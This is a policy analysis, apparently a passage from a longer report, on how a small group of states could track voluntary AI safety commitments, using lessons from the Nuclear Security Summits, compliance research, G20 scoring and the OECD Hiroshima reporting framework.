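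The circular gave states a place to keep the pledge but did not set up a way to check compliance. Subscribers have no duty to report, so a government that publishes nothing does not break the pledge's terms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide suggests that subscribers publish summaries of their laws, the main findings of their peer reviews with sensitive details removed, and the number of staff who have passed a certification course.

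The promise to host peer reviews is the easiest to check, because the IAEA organises many of them. Holgate (2025) reports in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that the agency carried out three in 2024, down from five or six a year before the pandemic. At three a year, 38 subscribers would each host one about every thirteen years, even if no other country asked for a review. Holgate also finds that the idea of demonstrable competence has dropped out of discussions on nuclear security, although a popular certification programme for staff survives.

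Another gift basket shows that a reporting form is not enough either. Twenty-one countries support INFCIRC/912, a pledge to reduce civilian use of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that includes a form for reporting progress to the IAEA. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report* surveys six of these countries that possess HEU. Of the six, only Australia and Norway had ever used the form, and neither used it in 2023.

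### The Nuclear Security Contact Group

The sherpas, the senior officials who prepared the summits, had met regularly for six years, and their meetings would have ended with the summits. One of the 2016 "gift baskets", or joint pledges by groups of states, therefore created the Nuclear Security Contact Group. Canada, the first convener, sent the group's principles to the International Atomic Energy Agency that October on behalf of forty governments, and the agency published them as INFCIRC/899. The founding members included the United States, China, India and Israel, but not Russia. INTERPOL and the UN also took part.

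The IAEA's *Communication dated 24 October 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016) contains the text, which is barely a page long. Each member names a senior official to take part. The group meets once a year alongside the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna, which most of the officials' governments attend anyway, and at other meetings when useful. They discuss new problems, keep in touch with industry and outside experts, and "promote and assess" the implementation of earlier commitments, including the national pledges and gift baskets. They can also recommend that their leaders hold another summit. Any country that shares the goals can join by contacting the convener.

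This is close to what a contact group on AI commitments would need, but the principles set no length for the convener's term and provide no staff or budget. They mention assessing commitments but not how to do it, and nobody has to submit a report. Forty members is also far more than the four to six states Whitfield found in most successful groups of friends.

Some public evidence shows that the group was active in its early years. By April 2019 at least seven more governments, including Malaysia, Qatar and Pakistan, had apparently joined, judging by the letters on the IAEA's page for the circular. The group met in Vienna on 20 September 2018, as a new convener took over. Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, told the meeting that the summits had been a time of "promise-making" and that the group's job was "promise-keeping". In the same remarks, published as *Nuclear Security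 Challenges and Opportunities* (2018), he mentioned that responsibility for the subject in Washington had moved from the White House to the State Department. The State Department is a normal place for it, but is one step further from the president.

The American government was less satisfied a year later. In a speech published as *Nuclear Security* (2019), Ford admitted that progress had been "slower than we had hoped", even among the group's members. Some of them seemed to assume that attending proved their commitment. Ford named two results. The members had written a paper, "Our Collective Commitment", which set out priorities such as better national laws and protection against insiders, and they had helped persuade the IAEA to spend more of its regular budget on nuclear security.

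The budget is the better example of follow-up. In 2018 the IAEA's nuclear security division relied on voluntary contributions for about 85% of its operating budget, so its work depended on what donors chose to give each year. The group's members also belong to the agency and could argue there for steadier funding. Ford represented one of those members and offered no proof that the group caused the increase. But the effect is plausible, because forty governments making the same request in one organisation are hard to ignore.

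The page for INFCIRC/899 lists no new letters after April 2019, and in June 2025 Holgate described the group as "moribund". But its website still had a record of who had promised what, and Holgate relied on it to find out which countries had recently joined the various summit circulars.

### Did progress slow down without the leaders?

In March 2016 Cann and colleagues warned that governments would soon lose an important incentive. Countries had hurried to finish projects before each summit because their leaders did not want to look weak on security in front of other leaders. Without that deadline, nuclear security could become a technical matter again.

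Much of the later evidence fits the warning. Holgate, who worked on nuclear terrorism in Obama's White House, writes that nuclear security is now in a "phase of regression". Most of the eleven circulars from the summits are dormant, and only one, on insider threats, had gained any new countries in the previous five years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2023 index, 24 of the 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had publicly reported on their progress in the past two years. More than 90% of the summit participants, a somewhat different set of countries, had reported in 2012 and 2014.

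Some hoped that the IAEA's conferences on nuclear security would replace the summits. Ministers adopted a declaration at the December 2016 conference, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA States Recommit Themselves to Nuclear Security Enhancements* (2016). In May 2024 Iran's objection prevented ministers from adopting another declaration, as Davenport reports in *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (2024). Fewer ministers attended that year.

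The slowdown has possible causes besides the end of the summits, and some of it would have come even if leaders had kept meeting every two years. Many of the countries that were willing to give up their highly enriched uranium had already done so, and the rest were unwilling or faced technical obstacles. Fewer countries were left to ratify the treaties. The pandemic interrupted visits and used up money, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States began to cut its own programmes.

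However, Ford complained about slow progress in December 2019, before the pandemic and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ford and Holgate served presidents from opposing parties, and Ford thought Obama's four-year goal had been unrealistic, so their agreement that attention faded is more convincing than either account alone. The loss of the leaders' deadline was probably one of the main reasons, although nobody can say how much it mattered.

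Some of the summits' work has continued. At the 2024 conference, countries agreed on two new joint statements that became IAEA circulars, so governments still use the gift-basket method without a leaders' summit. All new research reactors now run on low-enriched uranium, which is much less useful for a bomb. The treaty amendment remains in force for every country that ratified it, even if the summits no longer get ministers' attention.

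### What did Russia's absence in 2016 change?

Of the 53 countries that the United States invited to the last summit, only Russia declined. This was a serious loss, because Russia holds some of the world's largest stocks of nuclear material and had taken back Soviet-supplied highly enriched uranium from Ukraine, Poland and other countries. But relations had already broken down by 2014, when Russia suspended work with the United States on securing Russian nuclear sites after about twenty years of cooperation.

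The other 52 countries went ahead without Russia and agreed on more gift baskets than at any earlier summit. They also adopted the communiqué and the action plans. In the short term, Russia's absence had little effect on what the others could promise.

Russia was not a founding member of the Contact Group, so the annual meeting on summit commitments began without one of the countries that mattered most to carrying them out. One of the five action plans also relied on the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which Russia co-chaired with the United States. That arrangement lasted for several years, and in 2019 the members confirmed both countries as co-chairs for another term. Ford called their cooperation a rare bright spot in relations between them.

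The initiative's members later suspended it because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together. It had 89 member countries but no secretariat, according to King's College London's *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (2022), so no permanent staff could continue the work when the co-chairs could not work together. A new body, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, replaced it. An AI group with two rival powers as permanent co-chairs would run the same risk.

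Moving the work to the IAEA also changed who could block it. Obama chose which countries to invite to the summits, and Iran was not invited. At the IAEA, governments adopt nuclear security declarations by consensus, so Iran could block a text that many other members supported. Circulars avoid this problem because only the countries that sign them have to agree. The most useful part of the nuclear model for AI may be that a few governments can adopt a specific promise, publish it, and let others join when they are ready.

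### The agency that AI does not have

Nuclear security differed from AI mainly in that a technical agency already existed to take on the work. By 2010 the IAEA had been advising governments on protecting nuclear material for almost forty years. It had revised its central recommendations several times, and since 1995 it had kept a database of incidents in which material went missing or was found with people not authorized to have it. It had staff who could arrange peer reviews, a fund that donors could pay into, and an annual conference where the Contact Group could meet.

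The IAEA also has routines that continue whether or not leaders are interested. Each year its members request a report on its nuclear security work, and the director general writes one. The *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) covers the twelve months to June 2025, when the Contact Group was barely functioning. The report mostly covers the agency's own activities, so it does not replace a review of what each country promised at the summits. But the agency has records, experts and a meeting place for officials who want to revive that work.

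A permanent agency does not guarantee money or political support, because governments can withhold money from it almost as easily as they can stop attending an informal group. The United States provided about a third of the voluntary nuclear security fund in 2016 and 2017, and Holgate reports that the fund's resources and number of donors are now shrinking. Staff have struggled to offer all the courses that the IAEA planned for a new training centre outside Vienna.

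AI has only parts of such a system, spread across different bodies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on testing methods, and the staff behind the International AI Safety Report collect evidence. Neither is responsible for keeping a record of governments' promises or sending experts to review them. If the nine Paris states agreed on a precise promise about incident reports and wanted to open it to every country, France would probably have to keep the list of members, answer questions about the wording and arrange the reviews itself. Unless governments build an AI counterpart to the IAEA, the convener of an AI contact group will have to do much of the work that Canada could leave to the IAEA.

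## Do states keep promises that nobody can enforce, and how can others tell?

Governments completed about 80% of their pledges from the first Nuclear Security Summit within two years, although nobody could penalise them for breaking one. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether such figures show that states usually keep their word or that they mostly promise what they were going to do anyway. The two explanations call for different kinds of follow-up.

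### Two explanations for high compliance

*On Compliance* (1993), by the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states usually keep their treaty commitments. Much of its reasoning also applies to looser promises. Governments negotiate agreements that suit them, and officials then follow the agreed rule because reopening the question every time would be a lot of work. Most governments also feel some obligation to do what they said. When a state falls short, it is usually because the text is vague, the government lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or the change takes longer than the negotiators expected.

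Reporting under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, fits this account. Many developing countries at first failed to report which chemicals they used and how much, largely because they lacked people who could collect the data. Chayes and Chayes recommend that those overseeing an agreement work on clear wording, regular reports and technical help. They favor these over sanctions, which governments seldom use and which also hurt the states that impose them.

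In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accept that states comply with most agreements, but ask how much those agreements require. They define the "depth" of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States will keep a shallow agreement without any threat of punishment, because they gain little by breaking it. They gain more by breaking a deep agreement, so it will last only if cheats face a penalty large enough to cancel the gain.

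A promise that every government keeps may change less than one that only half of them keep. Suppose ten governments promise to publish a national AI strategy when nine are already drafting one. All ten publish, so compliance is 100%, but the promise changed the conduct of at most one government. If the same ten promise to block any model that fails an outside test and only five do so, compliance is 50%, but the promise has changed much more.

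Researchers have used data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to test whether commitments change what governments do or mostly attract governments that would have complied anyway. Governments that accept Article VIII of the IMF's rules commit not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted this commitment were less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein replied that most of these governments would have avoided restrictions anyway. After she corrected for this statistically, the commitment itself seemed to have little effect. In a response the same year, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect.

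That dispute drew on decades of data from many countries. Nobody will have comparable data on AI pledges for a long time, so a contact group will have to ask, for each promise, what the government would have done without it.

Tanker owners have kept at least one demanding rule when others could see whether they complied. *Regime Design Matters* (Ronald Mitchell, 1994) compared two sets of rules on oil pollution. One limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where almost nobody was watching, and crews often broke it. The other required owners to fit expensive equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water. Nearly all complied, because port inspectors could see whether the equipment was there and governments could detain ships that lacked it. Both sides of the debate can use this case, since visibility and the threat of a penalty worked together.

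### What each view predicts for AI pledges

If Chayes and Chayes are right, AI promises will fail mostly where the wording is loose or where a ministry has nobody who understands the subject, so a standard form, a named contact and some training should raise compliance noticeably. If Downs and his colleagues are right, governments will keep the easy promises with or without help, and will break or water down the ones that hurt their own companies. In that case, a better form would make the record of compliance more accurate but would not improve compliance itself.

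Martin-Bariteau, the Canadian scholar who wanted regulators to follow up the Paris Declaration, is closer to the second view. He told Global News that voluntary commitments would not work "because it hasn't worked before".

Ministers promised thresholds in Seoul but never published them. This failure can't settle the argument, because either the vagueness of the task or the burden on governments could explain it.

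The nine states behind the Paris Declaration could provide a better test. Sierra Leone has far fewer AI specialists than France or Canada, but no frontier developer to protect. The Canadian government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before signing, and Cohere signed as well. If capacity is the main problem, Sierra Leone should fall behind most often. If the main problem is the burden on domestic developers, France and Canada should fall behind on promises that affect Mistral AI or Cohere. Nine states are too few for a statistical test, but a convener could still watch for these patterns.

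A convener could also offer help to any government that misses a date and learn something from how it responds. A government that accepts the help and then delivers probably lacked capacity, while one that declines and misses the next date too probably had another reason.

Downs and his colleagues' argument also gives a reason to start with incident sharing. If one government withholds its reports, the others can withhold theirs, a small penalty that no central body has to impose. Governments have no such simple response when one of them fails to restrain a company, because the others would gain nothing by relaxing their own rules.

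### How the G20 Research Group scores a promise

Testing any of these predictions requires a measure of compliance. One of the best-known measures comes from the G20 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto. Its analysts choose a few promises from each G20 summit, look for evidence of what every member did, and give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none.

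One of the nine promises that they followed from the September 2023 summit in New Delhi was about AI. The leaders said they would work together "to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report*, cover the period up to 19 May 2024, about eight months. They give +1 to eighteen of the twenty members, 0 to Argentina and Mexico, and −1 to nobody. The average is:

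(18 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 0.90

The group also converts its averages to percentages. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 turns a scale from −1 to +1 into one from 0 to 1:

(0.90 + 1) / 2 = 0.95, or 95%

The share of members that complied fully was 90%. The figure is 95% because the conversion counts a member with partial compliance as 50%, and a reader could easily mistake it for the share of members that complied. The figure would also have been 95% if nineteen members had complied fully and one had done nothing, so different records can produce the same result.

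### Why 95% reveals so little

The promise was so loosely worded that almost any activity could satisfy it. For full marks, the analysts required a member to promote international cooperation on AI and to further discussions on international governance. But they defined "promote" to include supporting or renewing old efforts, so a member did not have to start anything new. A verbal affirmation or sharing knowledge about AI at an international organisation could count as cooperation.

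The analysts also treated work on international governance as a form of cooperation, so one action could meet both requirements. In principle, a government that took part in a single working group on AI standards could score the same as one that spent eight months negotiating a treaty.

It was hard for a country to score −1. The analyst who scored Argentina gave the country credit for agreeing to a March 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on AI and sustainable development. The Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, so by the same reasoning all nineteen countries in the ranking would get credit. If those countries had done nothing else and scored 0, and the EU, the twentieth member, had done nothing and scored −1, the average would have been −0.05, and the G20 would still have scored 47.5%.

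Argentina's score also depended on a judgement that another analyst might have made differently. In October 2023 its government held a regional AI conference, partly to examine guidelines for regulating AI in South America. The analyst did not consider this strong enough for full marks, although it sounds like a discussion of international governance.

A larger problem, of the kind Downs and his colleagues described, is that the leaders promised something many of them were already doing. The British government had announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, three months before the G20 leaders met. A government that attended in November and signed the declaration could reasonably claim to have met both halves of the G20 promise. All sixteen G20 members that signed at Bletchley scored +1. Argentina and Mexico, the two with a lower score, did not sign. Russia and South Africa also scored +1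 without signing, so signing was not the only way to get full marks. But the score probably reflects how busy AI diplomacy was that year more than the effect of the promise in New Delhi.

The analysts' entry on AI runs to more than fifty pages and lists what each government did, with dates and sources. An official who wanted to question another government about its record would find those pages much more useful than the percentage.

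A contact group could avoid part of the problem by asking two questions about each promise. For the whistleblower channels in the Paris Declaration, it would ask whether a government has a confidential channel now and whether it already had one on 9 November 2026. A government that answers yes to both has kept its promise and deserves credit for that, but the declaration did not cause it to set up the channel.

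### Do deadlines and ministerial meetings help?

Research on older summits suggests that how well states keep a promise depends a good deal on its subject. In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored the economic promises of G7 leaders and found an average of about 0.3, where 1 meant a promise was fully kept. Promises on trade averaged about 0.7. Countries differed less, with Canada and the United Kingdom at about 0.4 and France and the United States at about 0.25. Von Furstenberg and Daniels looked mainly at economic results, which governments control less than they control their own actions, and this is one reason not to compare their 0.3 with the Toronto group's 0.90.

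John Kirton, who directs the Toronto group, and two colleagues studied the health promises G8 leaders made from 1996 to 2006 in *Making G8 Leaders Deliver* (2007). They advised the leaders to define their promises better and set a one-year deadline for keeping them. They also wanted a G8 forum for health ministers, who could work on health between summits.

Setting deadlines and holding ministerial meetings is sensible, but it is difficult to prove that either improves compliance. Leaders may attach deadlines mainly to promises they already expect to keep. Ministers are more likely to meet about subjects their governments care about, and those governments might have acted without the meeting. A deadline also gives analysts something definite to look for, so some of the apparent improvement could come from better measurement.

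The scale makes differences look more precise than they are. With twenty members, raising one member's score by one step (from 0 to +1, say) adds 2.5 percentage points. A ten-point advantage for promises with deadlines would mean that four G20 members scored one step higher on a typical promise. In the G7, with the EU as an eighth member, each step is worth 6.25 points, so the same advantage would be less than two steps. A few generous readings of the evidence could produce a gap of that size.

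After the Seoul summit, companies and ministers worked towards the same deadline, but only the companies produced much, so a deadline alone is not enough.

The conveners of the Call could easily get somewhat better evidence. They could pick half of the thirty or so signatories at random, ask them to report on one promise by March, and ask the rest to report by September. In April they could use public sources to check what all of the governments had done. If the first half had done noticeably more, the request was probably the reason, since the order was random. With so few governments, only a large difference would be convincing.

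### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

The closest thing to a standing report on companies' AI promises comes from the G7. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, they asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

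The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched the full version on 7 February 2025, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The questions follow the code of conduct's eleven actions. They cover, for example, how an organisation assesses and manages risks, reports incidents and shares information, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations answer online, and the OECD publishes the answers on its AI website. Because everyone answers the same questions, a reader can compare two companies more easily than by reading their separate safety frameworks.

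The weak point is verification. CADE notes that the OECD itself says appearing on the list is not an endorsement or a certification. Readers get each company's description of itself and must look elsewhere for evidence that it is accurate. The form also asks mostly about practices, so a company can explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities without disclosing what it found in its latest model.

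In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the first reports, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The analysis is useful for judging the companies that reported, but reporting was voluntary, so a developer with poor safeguards could stay out.

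Participation has also been slow to grow. The first round produced 25 reports. On 4 May 2026, about a year after that round's original deadline, still 25 organisations had published reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American nonprofit.

Later that month the OECD launched version 2.0, a shorter form that is open to organisations that use or supply AI as well as those that develop it. The OECD made particular efforts to attract small and medium-sized firms. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the form, about twice the number of organisations that had published a report three weeks earlier. Somebody will need to follow up these pledges too. The OECD planned to include reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis, and it invites organisations to update their answers every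 year.

Chayes and Chayes would recommend a change like the shorter form, because a small company may fail to report simply for lack of staff. But as more kinds of organisation take part, the total number of reports will become a worse measure for frontier safety, because it could rise from 25 to 100 without including one more frontier developer. A contact group that used the reports should count frontier developers separately.

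The framework's sponsors have given it uneven attention. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts from the Évian summit in June 2026, only weeks after the update. Their silence may not matter much, because OECD staff can collect and publish the reports without them, but it does remove one reason for a reluctant company to take part.

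The process also has a group of friends, where supportive governments meet and outside organisations can take part as partners. The group adopted its 2026 action plan in Tokyo in March of that year. But the reporting form is for organisations, and G7 governments do not use it to report on their own AI promises. The process has no equivalent of the progress reports that governments wrote about themselves for the nuclear summits.

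### Who has offered to track the summit promises?

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities and civil society groups, offered to fill part of this gap. After the New Delhi summit in February 2026, it promised to track progress on past and future commitments from the AI summits. It aims to be able to state what participants agreed at each summit and "exactly where we stand on implementation", according to its *Building Momentum*. It planned to discuss past achievements at two UN meetings in 2026 and to hold regular video calls from that spring to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit.

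A tracker covering all the summits would be new. The Midas Project and METR tracked one promise made by companies, but nobody has done the same for most of the promises governments made at the summits. Partnership on AI also has contacts in both industry and government, so it could ask for missing information privately before reporting a gap publicly, much as Cann and colleagues did when they sent draft country profiles to embassies.

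The announcement gave no date for the first results and did not explain how Partnership on AI would decide whether a promise had been kept. Judging companies' promises will be especially awkward because large technology companies founded the organisation and have helped to fund it, and some of them signed the Seoul commitments. Partnership on AI could deal with this conflict of interest by publishing its evidence and letting an outside group decide the doubtful cases.

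The offer also covers only commitments made at the summits. The Call and the Paris Declaration came from separate meetings, so Partnership on AI would have to widen its plan to include them. Otherwise the plan would leave out the newest and most detailed promises.

### A register entry for one promise

A register lists promises and records the same few facts about each. The Paris Declaration's promise about evaluation findings is a good one to try in a register, because outsiders could see the results. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The wording is the same in the texts from the Government of the Netherlands and the Prime Minister of Canada.

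The table shows what the declaration provides on each of the promise's three tasks and, in a fourth line, on what might go into the repository. "Blank" means that the declaration leaves the point open.

| Task | Owner | Date | Evidence | Status at signing, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a standard format | **Blank** ("we" covers all signatories) | **Blank** | **Blank**; a published template would do | Promised |
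| Publish non-sensitive findings in that format | Each signatory that evaluates models, by implication | **Blank** | The published findings; **blank** on who decides what is sensitive | Promised; needs the format |
| Create a public repository | **Blank** | **Blank** | A site that anyone can open | Promised |
| Add test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results | **Blank** | **Blank** | **Blank** | Optional; the text says "could" |

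The blanks matter more because the tasks depend on one another. For example, until somebody writes a standard format, a company that has published nothing can fairly cite the lack of one.

The convener could propose entries for the blanks and set a deadline for signatories to object. For example, a government institute with testing experience could circulate a draft format by 1 March 2027, and the signatories could adopt it by 1 May. Each company would then publish its findings within thirty days of releasing a new frontier model. The OECD already runs a public site for company reports, so it could be asked to host the repository, although its current form would need extra fields for test results.

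The word "non-sensitive" needs its own entry. A company has good reasons to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, but it could also call an embarrassing result sensitive. The format could require a company to list every test it ran and give a short reason for each result it withheld, so that readers would know how much was missing.

The register should also record how the convener described the promise at the time. Macron wrote on the day, in a post that Stanciuc reproduces, that everyone had committed to better independent and public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models. The declaration is more cautious, and his description does not bind the companies, but an official can cite it to ask one of them politely why it has published so little.

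Before the first check, somebody would need to record what each signatory published before November 2026. Several of the companies already release test results with their new models, each in its own way. If they upload the same documents to a shared site, the repository will look full, but readers still won't be able to compare models. The register would then list the repository as done and the format as overdue.

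The status column needs only five fixed terms: promised, under way, done, overdue, and "cannot tell". Without "cannot tell", an official who finds no evidence may write "not done", which is a stronger claim. The signatory should have two weeks to correct an entry before it appears, and the register should show the date of the last check.

The convener would also have to resolve the conflicting lists of signatories before anyone could call a company's findings overdue. Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc. The register could still list each of them as "no promise made", so that nobody assumes a full set of entries covers the whole industry.

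## Who should belong, and can a group work without the United States and China?

A group that follows up promises has to be small enough for its members to question one another, but outsiders also have to accept its right to ask. Velasco and colleagues see this as a core tension in deciding whom to invite to an AI summit. If every state can come, the decisions carry more weight, but the states find it harder to agree on anything specific. A dozen states could agree sooner, but those left out would question how the members were chosen.

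Membership also affects what a group discusses. Before the UN held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, it collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only kind of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other kinds ranked safety first. A group of 150 governments would probably spend much of its time on training, computing power and access to models. Those are reasonable aims, but the group might never ask who had set up a whistleblower channel.

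### Three membership rules, tested on sixteen participants

In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues suggested sixteen possible participants for a core track on advanced AI: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their criteria included a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its experts and its regulation. Other countries could join a second, broader track on AI in the public interest.

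All sixteen on the list took part in the Bletchley summit. The thirteen Bletchley participants not on the list include all three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), both Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile) and Switzerland, which will host the next summit. Finland and Norway, which launched the Call, were not at Bletchley and are not on the list.

The table applies three simpler rules to the sixteen.

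| Rule | Test | Who stays | Who drops out | Who could come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that host frontier developers | A company based there signed the Seoul safety pledge | Canada, China, the EU, France, South Korea, the UAE, the UK, the US | Australia, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain | Nobody |
| States willing to do the work | The state signed the Paris Declaration by 10 November 2026 | Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, the UK | Australia, China, the EU, Germany, India, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the US | Bahrain, Finland, Norway, Sierra Leone |
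| Regional balance | Three seats for each of the UN's five regional groups | Three of the six Asian participants and three of the ten Western ones | The other ten | Nine states from Africa, Eastern Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean |

Hosting a frontier developer is a less objective test than it sounds, because the result depends on how one defines the frontier. A broad definition keeps in the EU, whose law covers Mistral AI, and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. A stricter one shortens the list. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Brookings, cites South Korean government figures showing that the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. A group of the top two would consist of the two governments that signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. The rule does bring in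 the governments that can give orders to developers, but those governments also have the most reason to protect those companies.

Willingness is harder to measure, and a signature is poor evidence of it. Singapore did not sign the Paris Declaration, but it proposed the pilot on incident reports. The Somali piracy group used a better test by asking for a "tangible contribution". An AI group could ask each applicant to take on one job, such as drafting the incident form or hosting the first peer review, and to name the official who will do it.

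Choosing members for regional balance would change the list most. Counting the EU, ten of the sixteen belong to the UN's Western group and six to its Asia-Pacific group, while the other three groups have none. But a country given a seat for its region may not be able to do the work or speak for its neighbours. Kenya, for example, can report how its own hospitals use an American model but has no mandate to speak for Senegal.

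For follow-up, willingness is the best of the three rules, because most of the work is routine and a reluctant member will neglect it. But the volunteers may all come from one part of the world. Four of the nine Paris states are in the EU or apply most of its single-market law, and only one is in Africa. The group could therefore start with about six states that have each accepted a task and reserve two or three more places for regions that have no volunteer. Velasco and colleagues describe a similar mix of a permanent core and guests chosen by the host, and warn that the two could come into conflict. Giving the regional members the same say as the others would avoid some of that conflict.

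### Do small groups write rules for everyone else?

Critics of groups like the G7 often describe them as small clubs of rich countries that decide for the rest of the world. This criticism is especially strong for AI because developers sell the same models almost everywhere. If six governments agree on what counts as a serious incident and the large companies adopt their reporting form, a ministry in Ghana will probably end up using it too.

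A closed group of wealthy states would also make unequal influence over AI worse, because the states it left out already have the least. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. The panel traced the divide between countries partly to unequal access and partly to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops.

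The usual reply is to let any state join later, as with the IAEA's nuclear security circular. However, a state that joins later accepts a text that others wrote. Publishing drafts helps with this if the group does so before adopting them and leaves time for comments. Two months would be enough for an incident form. Publication also makes the papers somewhat less candid, because officials who expect to see them online will settle awkward points by telephone.

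Regional seats let some outsiders take part in the drafting. A small foreign ministry may have one person covering AI, cybercrime and telecommunications, so its seat will often be empty unless the convener pays for travel and holds most meetings by video.

The objection is weaker against a group that only checks its own members' promises. Norway and Canada can review each other's whistleblower channels without making rules for anyone. The objection becomes serious when the group moves from reviewing promises to drafting rules, for example on the thresholds promised in Seoul. Open papers and regional seats are most needed at that point.

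A larger meeting doesn't satisfy everyone who worries about legitimacy either. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), an article by the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital, describes leaving the New Delhi summit with "a sense of unease". Almost every AI topic was on the programme, which made it hard to build a coalition around any of them. The organisation wanted governments and campaigners to concentrate on what they could achieve in two years, such as red lines for certain uses, transparency guidelines, and standard ways to report incidents.

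### What the United States and China do instead

The United States prefers arrangements it leads. At home, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order rules out mandatory licensing and gives no purpose for the access beyond deciding which models the framework covers. Separately, a centre within NIST has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

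The main American project abroad is Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI that had 24 signatories by the end of June. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration as part of Pax Silica on 15 November, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Eight of the ten signatories are on the Oxford list of sixteen. Japan and the United Kingdom had signed the Paris Declaration six days earlier, so governments evidently feel they can join both.

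Partners of the United States may not always be free to join other groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters in August, that would tell partners they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, though the draft did not name China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. A group that tracks safety commitments duplicates nothing in Pax Silica, and its convener would be wise to explain that to Washington early.

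In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the Chinese organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It is to be a full international organisation in which states cooperate on innovation. Kazakhstan has joined both the organisation and Pax Silica. China has signed the main text of every AI summit except Seoul's, so its absence from the two declarations of autumn 2026 does not show that it rejects joint statements on AI.

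US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who attended the Paris meeting in November without signing, is the administration's main contact with China on AI risk. In September, he had proposed an AI incident reporting system to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, according to VietNamNet's Vietnamese-language report *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Bessent was therefore the official best placed to connect France's group with the talks between the two largest AI powers. Observer status would let his staff keep attending without the president having to sign anything.

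### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the proposal at their Washington summit that month. On 25 September the White House announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump prefers to call the technology "Super Intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept the term AI when it confirmed both measures the next day. Neither government defined an incident or named the agency that would use the channel.

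VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes American specialists on what it would take to make the channel work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and some technical staff. Triolo thought an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

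A contact group would face the same problems and have more governments to satisfy. Chan's threshold is also much higher than the one in Singapore's proposal, which includes near misses. Warnings between rivals have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously, while a group needs many small reports to learn from accidents. The two systems could coexist without much overlap.

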